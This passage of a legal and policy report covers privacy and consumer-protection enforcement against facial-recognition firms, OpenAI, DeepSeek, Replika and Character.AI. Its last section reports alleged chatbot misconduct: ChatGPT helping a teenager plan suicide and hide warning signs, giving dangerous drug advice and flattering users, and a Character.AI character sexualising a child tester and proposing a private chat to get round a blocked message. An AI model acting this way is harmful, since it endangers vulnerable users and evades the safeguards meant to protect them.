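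### What private lawsuits achieved in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before Clearview existed. Before a private company collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing and get their written consent. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, without having to prove that they lost money. Those sums can threaten the survival of a company that has scanned millions of faces. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging feature.

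The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued Clearview under the act in 2020 with several organisations that represent vulnerable people, such as survivors of domestic violence. In a settlement in May 2022, Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private businesses and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the state's police, for five years, and to let residents block searches for their faces.

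During the Illinois litigation, the company also blocked searches of photos taken in the state and set its system not to create vectors from new ones. It stopped making vectors from pictures on servers with Illinois IP addresses, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. These filters probably miss a lot of photos, because Clearview told the British tribunal that only about 2% of its images carried location data. For example, they could miss a portrait of a Chicago teacher posted on a national website without location data.

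The settlement has nevertheless changed Clearview's business more than any European fine. It ended most private sales across the United States, and a US court can enforce it against a US company. But police outside Illinois can still buy the service, and the ban on sales inside the state expires in 2027.

A separate group of lawsuits on behalf of people across the country has been less successful. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million on paper, for the people in its database. The stake's value would depend on Clearview's future success, so people who objected to the database would have a financial interest in the company's growth. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the deal, partly because it did not restrict Clearview's conduct. A federal judge approved it in March 2025.

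An appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges thought the lawyers had designed it largely to preserve their own chance of a big payment. The settlement covered people in Illinois, who had strong claims under the state's statute, and a nationwide group who mostly did not. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the court held that somebody representing the nationwide group should have agreed to its "meager" share before the lower court approved the settlement.

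Private suits have struggled where no statute of this kind exists. Canada's privacy commissioners found in 2020 that Cadillac Fairview, a shopping-centre operator, had used cameras in its electronic maps to analyse about five million images of visitors' faces without valid consent. A British Columbia judge refused to let a visitor bring a class action over this. The plaintiff had not shown that the class was identifiable, that its members' claims had enough in common, or that a class action was the best way to decide them, according to Bennett Jones' *Courts Continue Close Scrutiny of Privacy Class Actions* (2026). The province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in August 2026, according to Mach's *BCCA* (2026). Illinois lawmakers removed much of this difficulty by setting damages for each person in advance.

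### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC brought and settled a case against the company in December 2023. The case is the clearest example of unfairness law applied to an AI system that someone else had built and sold.

The chain gave its outside suppliers pictures of tens of thousands of people it called "persons of interest". Many of the pictures were of poor quality, because staff had taken them from security cameras or with their phones. When a shop camera picked up a face that seemed to match, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. Staff might then follow the customer, tell them to leave, search them or call the police.

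The FTC alleged that thousands of these matches were false. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 shops around the country, too many for anyone to have visited in that time. Staff also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track how often it was wrong afterwards. It also did not tell customers about the system, and told employees not to reveal it.

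The FTC had evidence that Rite Aid used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of the company's shops but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition. The FTC also had evidence that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

A deception case would have been difficult because Rite Aid had made almost no claims to customers about the system. The unfairness test suited the facts much better. Staff had detained people, accused them in public and stopped them from buying medicine, which made a stronger basis for the case than embarrassment alone. Customers could not reasonably avoid a system they did not know about. The benefits did not outweigh the harm, since a system that picks out the wrong person does little to prevent theft, and Rite Aid could have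 reduced errors with basic testing, better pictures and training.

The consent order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. If it uses such systems after the ban, it must test them regularly, tell people when it puts them on a watchlist, and stop if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid paid no fine, as is usual for a first breach of section 5. It was already under an FTC order, but that order concerned data security.

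The order came too late to help the people Rite Aid had stopped by mistake. The company had switched the cameras off more than three years earlier, in 2020, around the time that the news agency Reuters published a long investigation of them. Rite Aid said that it did so before the FTC began investigating. It then went bankrupt twice and closed its last shops in 2025. The case has mattered more as a warning to other retailers, although no judge has ruled on the FTC's legal theory.

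### Bunnings, Kmart and a New Zealand supermarket trial

Australian and New Zealand regulators have faced a harder question, because the systems they examined seem to have worked better than Rite Aid's. Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware chain, scanned everyone who entered 63 of its shops at various times between 2018 and 2021. It compared their faces with a list of people it had linked to theft, violence or threats. If there was no match, the system deleted the scan within milliseconds.

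In November 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner published a finding that Bunnings' use of facial recognition on its customers was unlawful. The country's Privacy Act treats biometric information as sensitive, and a business normally needs consent to collect it. The commissioner held that even a very brief scan counts as collection, and that Bunnings had scanned hundreds of thousands of innocent customers to find a few dangerous ones. Bunnings replied that a small group of repeat offenders caused about 70% of its incidents, and released footage of attacks on its staff.

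Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the commissioner's decision, and in February 2026 the tribunal overturned the most important part of it. The Privacy Act allows a business to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity. The tribunal accepted that Bunnings had such a belief, given the violence its staff faced and how quickly it deleted the other scans. But it agreed with the commissioner that the act applied, and it found that Bunnings had not told customers enough about the system.

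She had meanwhile ruled against Kmart, a department store chain with the same owner. Kmart scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 shops between 2020 and 2022, mainly to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. In September 2025 the commissioner announced that this was unlawful too, because Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with refund fraud and the system did little to prevent it. The tribunal's reasoning in the Bunnings case does not obviously extend to Kmart, because it is much easier to justify scanning every customer to protect staff from assault than to protect the company from refund fraud.

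In New Zealand the privacy commissioner was involved before the scanning started. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, ran a trial in 25 shops for seven months in 2024 while the commissioner monitored it. The watchlist covered people who had been violent or had committed other serious offences in the shop, and excluded children. Two trained employees had to check each alert before anyone approached the customer. The system scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and deleted almost all the scans within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches.

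An independent evaluation estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. Staff still made mistakes, including wrongly treating a Māori woman in Rotorua as a banned shoplifter. Her case added to concerns that nobody had tested the technology properly on New Zealand's population. In June 2025 the commissioner concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, but asked for improvements before any wider use. The finding gave other retailers a fairly specific example of what a lawful system would look like, which neither Rite Aid's settlement nor the first Bunnings decision had done.

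### Why the shops stopped and Clearview did not

Australia offers the closest comparison, because the same regulator applied the same Privacy Act to Clearview, Bunnings and Kmart. Bunnings and Kmart switched off their systems in July 2022, soon after the consumer group Choice exposed them and the regulator opened its investigations, and before either company had received an order. Clearview did receive an order, which stood after the company challenged it, but the regulator eventually stopped trying to enforce it.

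A retailer has premises, managers and bank accounts in the country, so a court can enforce an order against it. It also depends on business from the people it scans, who can shop elsewhere if they learn about the cameras. Clearview's paying customers are mostly police forces and government agencies, so it doesn't depend on business from the people in its database. It has no known assets in the EU. To collect a fine, a European authority would have to go to an American court, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

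The orders also require different things. Bunnings could comply by switching off cameras in particular buildings, but Clearview would have to work out which of its billions of faces belong to people in France or British Columbia, and most of the pictures don't reliably show where the person lives. The Illinois measures suggest that Clearview could probably do more than it admits. But it may be unable to separate everyone by country without identifying even more of the people in its database. An authority might do better to order Clearview to stop searching for anyone who appears to live in the country. The authority could then test compliance by submitting photographs of volunteers.

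The Dutch regulator also said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. A prosecution could lead to the managers' arrest if they travelled to Europe, but no prosecution appears to have begun by early December 2026.

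## ChatGPT and the use of personal data to train models

Clearview has avoided paying European fines partly because it has no office in the EU. OpenAI had none either when it launched ChatGPT, but it later set up a company in Dublin. In 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI because the Dublin company had become its official EU base while Italy was still investigating the launch. But the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, had already made OpenAI change ChatGPT in 2023 by banning it for about four weeks.

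### The Italian ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by March 2023 about 1.8 million people in Italy were using it each month. On 20 March a bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The bug affected at most 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed a fine on OpenAI.

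Press reports of the bug led the Garante to examine the whole service. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had trained its models on people's data without telling them and without a legal basis. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI did nothing to enforce its own ban on users under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

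On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month.

| What the Garante wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tell users and non-users how it trains on their data | Published a notice and linked to it before sign-up |
| Let people object to training | Offered an online form to people in Europe |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Accepted deletion requests and said it was still researching correction |
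| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interests instead |
| Screen out children by their stated age | Asked for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and told older children to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a real age check | Hired the age-verification company Yoti in September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing them first |

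ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Some of the changes OpenAI had made were modest. A ten-year-old could still enter a false date of birth, and OpenAI said users had been able to opt out of training since the launch, at first by writing to its support staff. But the ban clearly caused several other changes. OpenAI later described its age checks as voluntary, but the Garante found that it had not committed to considering them until after the order.

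### What the fine was for

The Garante kept investigating for another year and a half. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

The fine included €9 million for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the inadequate information campaign in 2023. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to tell the Garante about the bug. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that OpenAI had reported the bug to the Irish authority within the 72-hour deadline and assumed that Ireland would tell the other authorities. But OpenAI had no lead authority at the time, so it should have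 notified the authority of every country with affected users.

The GDPR requires a company to be able to prove that it chose a legal basis before it started using personal data, and the Garante penalised OpenAI for lacking that proof. OpenAI's first draft of its data protection assessment dated from February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch. The finding was narrower than many accounts of the case suggest, because the Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests can justify training on personal data. It passed that question to Ireland, along with the complaint about false statements.

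The transparency finding was stronger. At the time of the ban, the privacy policy was available only in English and contained no information for non-users about training. OpenAI replied that since 2016 it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents about its work. The Garante saw no reason why someone who had never used ChatGPT would look for them.

### Why the Rome court annulled it

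OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 a single judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it, and did not consider the other nine.

The case depended on a few dates. OpenAI set up its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Garante formally opened penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told OpenAI that it recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment. The DPC became OpenAI's lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule, almost nine months before the Garante decided the case.

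The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains a lead authority in the middle of a case. The judge therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the European Data Protection Board wrote at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The Board advised that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The judge accepted that the opinion was not binding law, but treated it as an authoritative guide. The Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024, but should have sent it to Dublin in February.

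The Garante had anticipated this problem by dividing the breaches into two groups. It kept those it thought had ended before 15 February 2024, such as the failure to report the bug, and sent those it thought were continuing to Ireland. It argued that the authority with power at the time of a completed breach should keep that power. It also pointed out that the Board had said its opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches.

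The judge did not read "mainly" as "only". She thought the Board was just recognising that a company is more likely to move its base during a long breach than a short one. She also saw practical problems with the Garante's approach. An authority would have to work out how long each breach had lasted before it knew whether it could hear the case, and two authorities could end up with different parts of the same dispute. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The judge also found that no exception to the one-stop-shop applied, including the one for urgent measures.

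The ruling may have left nobody able to judge the launch. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so the DPC may have no power over conduct that ended before that establishment existed. For example, the deadline for reporting the bug passed the day before OpenAI set up its Irish company. If they are right, a company could launch in Europe without an office and open one only when a fine looked likely. They think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is more optimistic in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) and expects the DPC to take up the allegations.

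The judge's rule is easy to apply because everyone can tell whether an authority has made its final decision. But the Board chose that cut-off partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself in charge, and the judge quoted that aim with approval. The rule serves that aim only if the DPC has power over the launch, and she did not explain why the DPC would have that power.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 ban. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land (2026), but no appeal seems to have been made public. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision on the launch either. So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained and launched ChatGPT.

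### When companies can train on personal data

The Board answered the question about legitimate interests in general terms in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The DPC had requested the opinion during a dispute with Meta over model training. The Board said companies can rely on legitimate interests if they pass a three-step test.

First, the company needs a lawful and specific interest, such as developing a chatbot to assist users, rather than a vague hope that the data will be useful one day. Second, the training must be necessary, meaning that the company could not reasonably achieve the same aim with less personal data or none. Third, the company must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, considering whether they made the information public themselves, how sensitive it is, and whether they could have expected this use. For example, someone who posted about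 an illness as a teenager ten years ago probably did not expect a company to train a chatbot on the post.

Safeguards can help a company pass the third step. For instance, it can remove names before training, or wait between collecting the data and using it so that people have time to object. The timing matters because it is much easier to leave someone's data out of a training set than to remove its influence from a finished model.

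The Board also concluded that a trained model can still contain personal data, although some developers had argued that models are anonymous because they store only numerical weights. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that a deliberate attack or an ordinary question would extract personal data it was trained on. Authorities can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the company might keep the benefit of unlawful training.

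The opinion gives companies and authorities a common set of questions, but it does not decide whether any particular company complies. It also leaves out some of the hardest questions, including how the stricter rules on health data and other sensitive information apply to training. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR to make clear that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, thinks this would go too far. In *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), he told The Irish Times that everything people had ever typed into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations".

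### What Ireland won without fines

The DPC is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies and has mostly tried to persuade them to change their plans. Its first major success with training data came in June 2024, when Meta agreed after talks with the DPC to pause its plan to train models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. noyb had complained that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for this.

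Meta resumed nearly a year later, in May 2025. It had written clearer notices, made it easier to object, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) says the new conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems too generous, because Meta still used people's posts unless they objected, which was what noyb had mainly opposed. A court in Cologne refused to stop the restart in an urgent case brought by a German consumer group, taking the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

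X was less cooperative. In 2024 it introduced a setting, on by default, that shared European users' posts with its chatbot Grok. X said it too relied on legitimate interests, but according to Kelly and O'Shea, complainants argued that its privacy policy did not make clear how this applied to training. In August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training, the first time any lead authority had used such a power against AI. X gave the court an undertaking to stop using the disputed posts, and in September made the undertaking permanent.

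The undertaking covered only public posts X collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it did not settle whether X could train on later posts. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

By 2026 companies also wanted to train models on data their AI agents collected. An agent that manages someone's email can read every message in the account, including those from people who have never heard of the agent. In November X confirmed that it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about people other than the user. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that the DPC had asked X to stop.

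Other companies had plans similar to X's. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reported that several companies had intended to train their models on private messages that agents could reach. The DPC told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. Several companies also promised the DPC that they would not train on health data and other sensitive information, but talks on that issue are continuing. These promises could protect many people, because most were made before any training took place.

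### The Irish authority's own figures

Most of this work gets no publicity. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported in September that it had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including some from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. In a speech described in Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a deputy commissioner said that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of those AI dealings.

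The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this system a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". It is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies show the DPC a product and their risk assessments before launching it in Europe, and the DPC recommends changes. In 2025 the DPC held 1,222 such discussions across all sectors, 498 of them with multinational technology companies, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

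Transparency was the most frequent problem, arising in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies said they had good reasons for withholding information, for example that criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC told companies that explaining their use of data afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. It also criticised notices that were hard to find or appeared in features people did not use.

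Reviewing products before launch makes sense, because a developer can more easily change its training data at that stage. But the figures mostly measure activity. The DPC says it secured "significant improvements", though outsiders can't easily check this because they rarely see the original plans or the advice. noyb has little confidence in the DPC, and became more critical in 2025 when Ireland appointed a former Meta policy executive as one of the DPC's three commissioners.

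### DeepSeek and the response outside Europe

Regulators can persuade only companies that are willing to talk to them. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop using Italians' data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, about a dozen European authorities have been able to investigate it separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, the company could bring all of those cases under one authority by opening an EU office before any of them ended in a final decision.

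South Korea achieved more than Italy did with DeepSeek because the company cooperated. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025 while the country's privacy regulator investigated. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April, about ten weeks after it was withdrawn. Korean users therefore got a somewhat better product, while Italy still has a ban.

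The same regulator had also fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $3,000) in July 2023 for being late to report the ChatGPT bug, which had affected 687 people in South Korea. The Garante later set a penalty of €320,000 for much the same failure, though fewer people were affected. The Korean fine was trivial for OpenAI, but the regulator imposed it only four months after the bug.

In June 2023, Japan's regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent and told it to explain in Japanese why it was collecting people's data. The regulator did not interrupt the service. In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in spring 2023, which was still running two years later.

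Brazil's handling of Meta is best compared with Ireland's. In July 2024 the Brazilian data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. Meta made similar concessions in Europe, but it paused training there for nearly a year.

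### One fine and "zero survivors"

The Cross-Border Data Forum article sums up Europe's record on generative AI as "one fine, zero survivors", which is accurate for the launch of ChatGPT. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations in 2023, and the Board set up a taskforce to coordinate them. According to the article, an official from another authority said soon after the Italian fine that its decision was also ready, but by March 2026 no authority other than Italy's had published a decision on OpenAI.

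The phrase would be misleading as a verdict on all European enforcement against generative AI, because it leaves out the fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot. It also counts only formal decisions, and the article argues that the emergency ban and the Irish talks achieved more than OpenAI's fine. The ban gave people a way to object within a month. The fine, even if the court had upheld it, would have cost OpenAI a small fraction of a year's revenue for conduct that had ended long before.

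Still, like the FTC's consent orders, the settlements and promises have left the law unclear. No authority has made a final decision, in a case against a major developer, on whether training a chatbot on public data was lawful. Each company can therefore negotiate its own terms. X accepted limits on one set of posts in 2024, and two years later the DPC had to ask it to stop training on another kind of data. A binding decision in the first dispute would have given the DPC a precedent to use against X and its competitors, though it might not have prevented the second dispute.

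Formal decisions also make it easier to check whether a company has obeyed. Anyone can read the Garante's nine conditions and compare them with what OpenAI did. The DPC has not named the companies that made promises in December 2026 or published the terms, so people whose messages pass through an AI agent have to rely on the DPC to find out whether a company breaks its promises.

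## Chatbots that harm their users: Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

The Garante blocked the companion chatbot Replika eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT, largely because of how Replika replied to children. Since then, regulators and bereaved families have alleged that several chatbots have shown minors sexual content, encouraged self-harm or delusions, given dangerous medical advice and made people emotionally dependent. European authorities have used data protection law to address these problems, while American states have used consumer protection law.

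The most serious allegations concern particular conversations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped 16-year-old Adam Raine plan his death, wrote a suicide note for him and advised him on hiding the signs from people who knew him. He killed himself in April 2025. The complaint also alleges that Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, faces similar accusations. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and a character who claimed to be 21 took part in a sexual exchange. When the company's filter blocked a message, the character suggested moving to a private chat.

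It is much harder to tell how common such harm is. Florida cites a study in which a psychiatrist tested how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers. Ninety percent of the time, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month. This shows the safeguards can fail, but not how many real teenagers get such advice. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but that may be because lonely people use it more.

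### Replika and data protection law

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Users create a "virtual friend" that can act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka marketed Replika as a way to improve people's emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The company said minors could not use it, but had no way of checking users' ages.

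In February 2023, after press reports about Replika's replies to children, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the app's developer, Luka, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. Privacy law applied because Replika has to process what users type in order to reply, and Luka needed a legal basis for that processing. The Garante reasoned that a contract could not be the basis for processing children's data, because children cannot make a valid contract for such a service under Italian law. Since Luka did not know which users were children, its lack of an age check became a data protection problem.

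The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025. According to the Garante's *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, Luka had not identified its legal bases by the time of the block, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka had since introduced an age check, but the Garante tested it and found several faults. The Garante therefore ordered the company to comply with the GDPR. It also opened a second investigation into how Luka trained its model.

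The European Data Protection Board lists "data protection by design" among the rules the Garante applied. This rule requires companies to build safeguards into a product from the start, and is probably the closest the GDPR comes to a product safety standard. But the safeguards only have to protect people's data and their rights over it. With a valid legal basis, a clear privacy policy and a good age check, Luka could probably satisfy most of the Garante's objections and still sell adults a companion that encourages them to become dependent on it. The law is more useful for children, because a working age check would keep many of them out.

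Luka has challenged the fine, and no ruling appears to be public. The judgment that annulled OpenAI's fine may not help Luka much, because that case depended on OpenAI's Irish company, while the Board lists Replika as a purely national case against an American company.

### The Belgian order

In November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority addressed how a company it did not name used conversations from its app for creating personalised chatbots to train its model. Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD* explains that the authority distinguished between ordinary and sensitive data in those conversations. It held that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train on the ordinary data, partly because users could reasonably expect this. But the company needed explicit consent to train on sensitive data, such as information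 about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, and it had not obtained it.

The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply. After that it will owe €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, or about €730,000 a year. The company had 30 days to appeal.

This is a clearer answer about training than most European authorities have given, but the distinction may be hard to apply. A message about a break-up can reveal the user's sexual orientation, and one about a bad night's sleep can reveal an illness. The company may have to ask all its users for explicit consent or leave many conversations out of its training data. Either measure would protect users' privacy but would not stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

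### The FTC's study and the states' lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm, and what they tell parents.

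The commissioners unanimously approved the orders under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders accused nobody of breaking the law. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, warned that such studies often take years. Nearly 15 months later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or brought a case as a result. Its October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported.

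The states moved faster, though they also began with warnings. By September 2025, 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies that they would hold them accountable for products that exploit children, according to PPC Land. That December, a bipartisan group demanded stronger safeguards in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

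Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* pointed out that other states could adapt the complaint to their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

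### What the complaints call deceptive and unfair

Florida's complaint treats the following statements and implications as deceptive.

| What OpenAI allegedly led people to believe | Why Florida says this was misleading |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe to use, including for teenagers | OpenAI knew it often gave false or dangerous information |
| OpenAI tests its models adequately for safety | It undermined safety work in the pursuit of profit |
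| ChatGPT can handle complex tasks, from farm records to healthcare | It is often wrong, and the advertisements did not mention this |
| ChatGPT has human qualities, as its use of "I" and emotional language suggests | It is a piece of software |

Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about the risks of self-harm, addiction and violence.

Florida's claims about teenagers are probably its strongest. OpenAI told parents in a LinkedIn post that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, and Florida can test that statement by posing as a teenager. A court could dismiss OpenAI's broader statement that safety is "core to our mission" as sales talk too vague to rely on. The claim about human qualities is weaker, because most adults know they are talking to a program, but it might still persuade a judge in a case about a 13-year-old or somebody with delusions.

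Florida separately objects to parts of ChatGPT's design as unfair practices. It says that OpenAI does not verify ages or ask parents for consent, makes tips on self-harm, eating disorders and mass murder readily available, and includes features that encourage compulsive use. Florida pays particular attention to GPT-4o, the model that Raine used. A memory feature, on by default, let ChatGPT bring up personal details from earlier conversations. The model also tended to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

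Florida can use a broader definition of unfairness than the FTC. Under Florida case law, a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, so the penalty could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if a court counted each child as a violation.

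The other states make many of the same allegations. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Several suits include the claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusions.

Kentucky accuses Character.AI of marketing itself as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), some characters came from children's programmes such as Paw Patrol and Bluey, while others called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Falsely claiming to be a psychologist is a fairly conventional deception, but Character.AI can argue that it did not make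 the claim, because it has told users that its characters are not real people and users created many of the characters themselves.

### How the companies have defended themselves

OpenAI has mostly talked in public about its safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections, in August 2026. After the October lawsuits, it said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' suits may date from before August. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. In a separate test described by Brinsa, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations.

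The companies have so far made their main legal defences in private lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the characters write. It compared its service to songs and video games that families had unsuccessfully blamed for suicides.

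In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design and a claim under the consumer protection act that Florida now uses against OpenAI. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties later settled. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, so appeal courts have had little chance to consider the speech defence.

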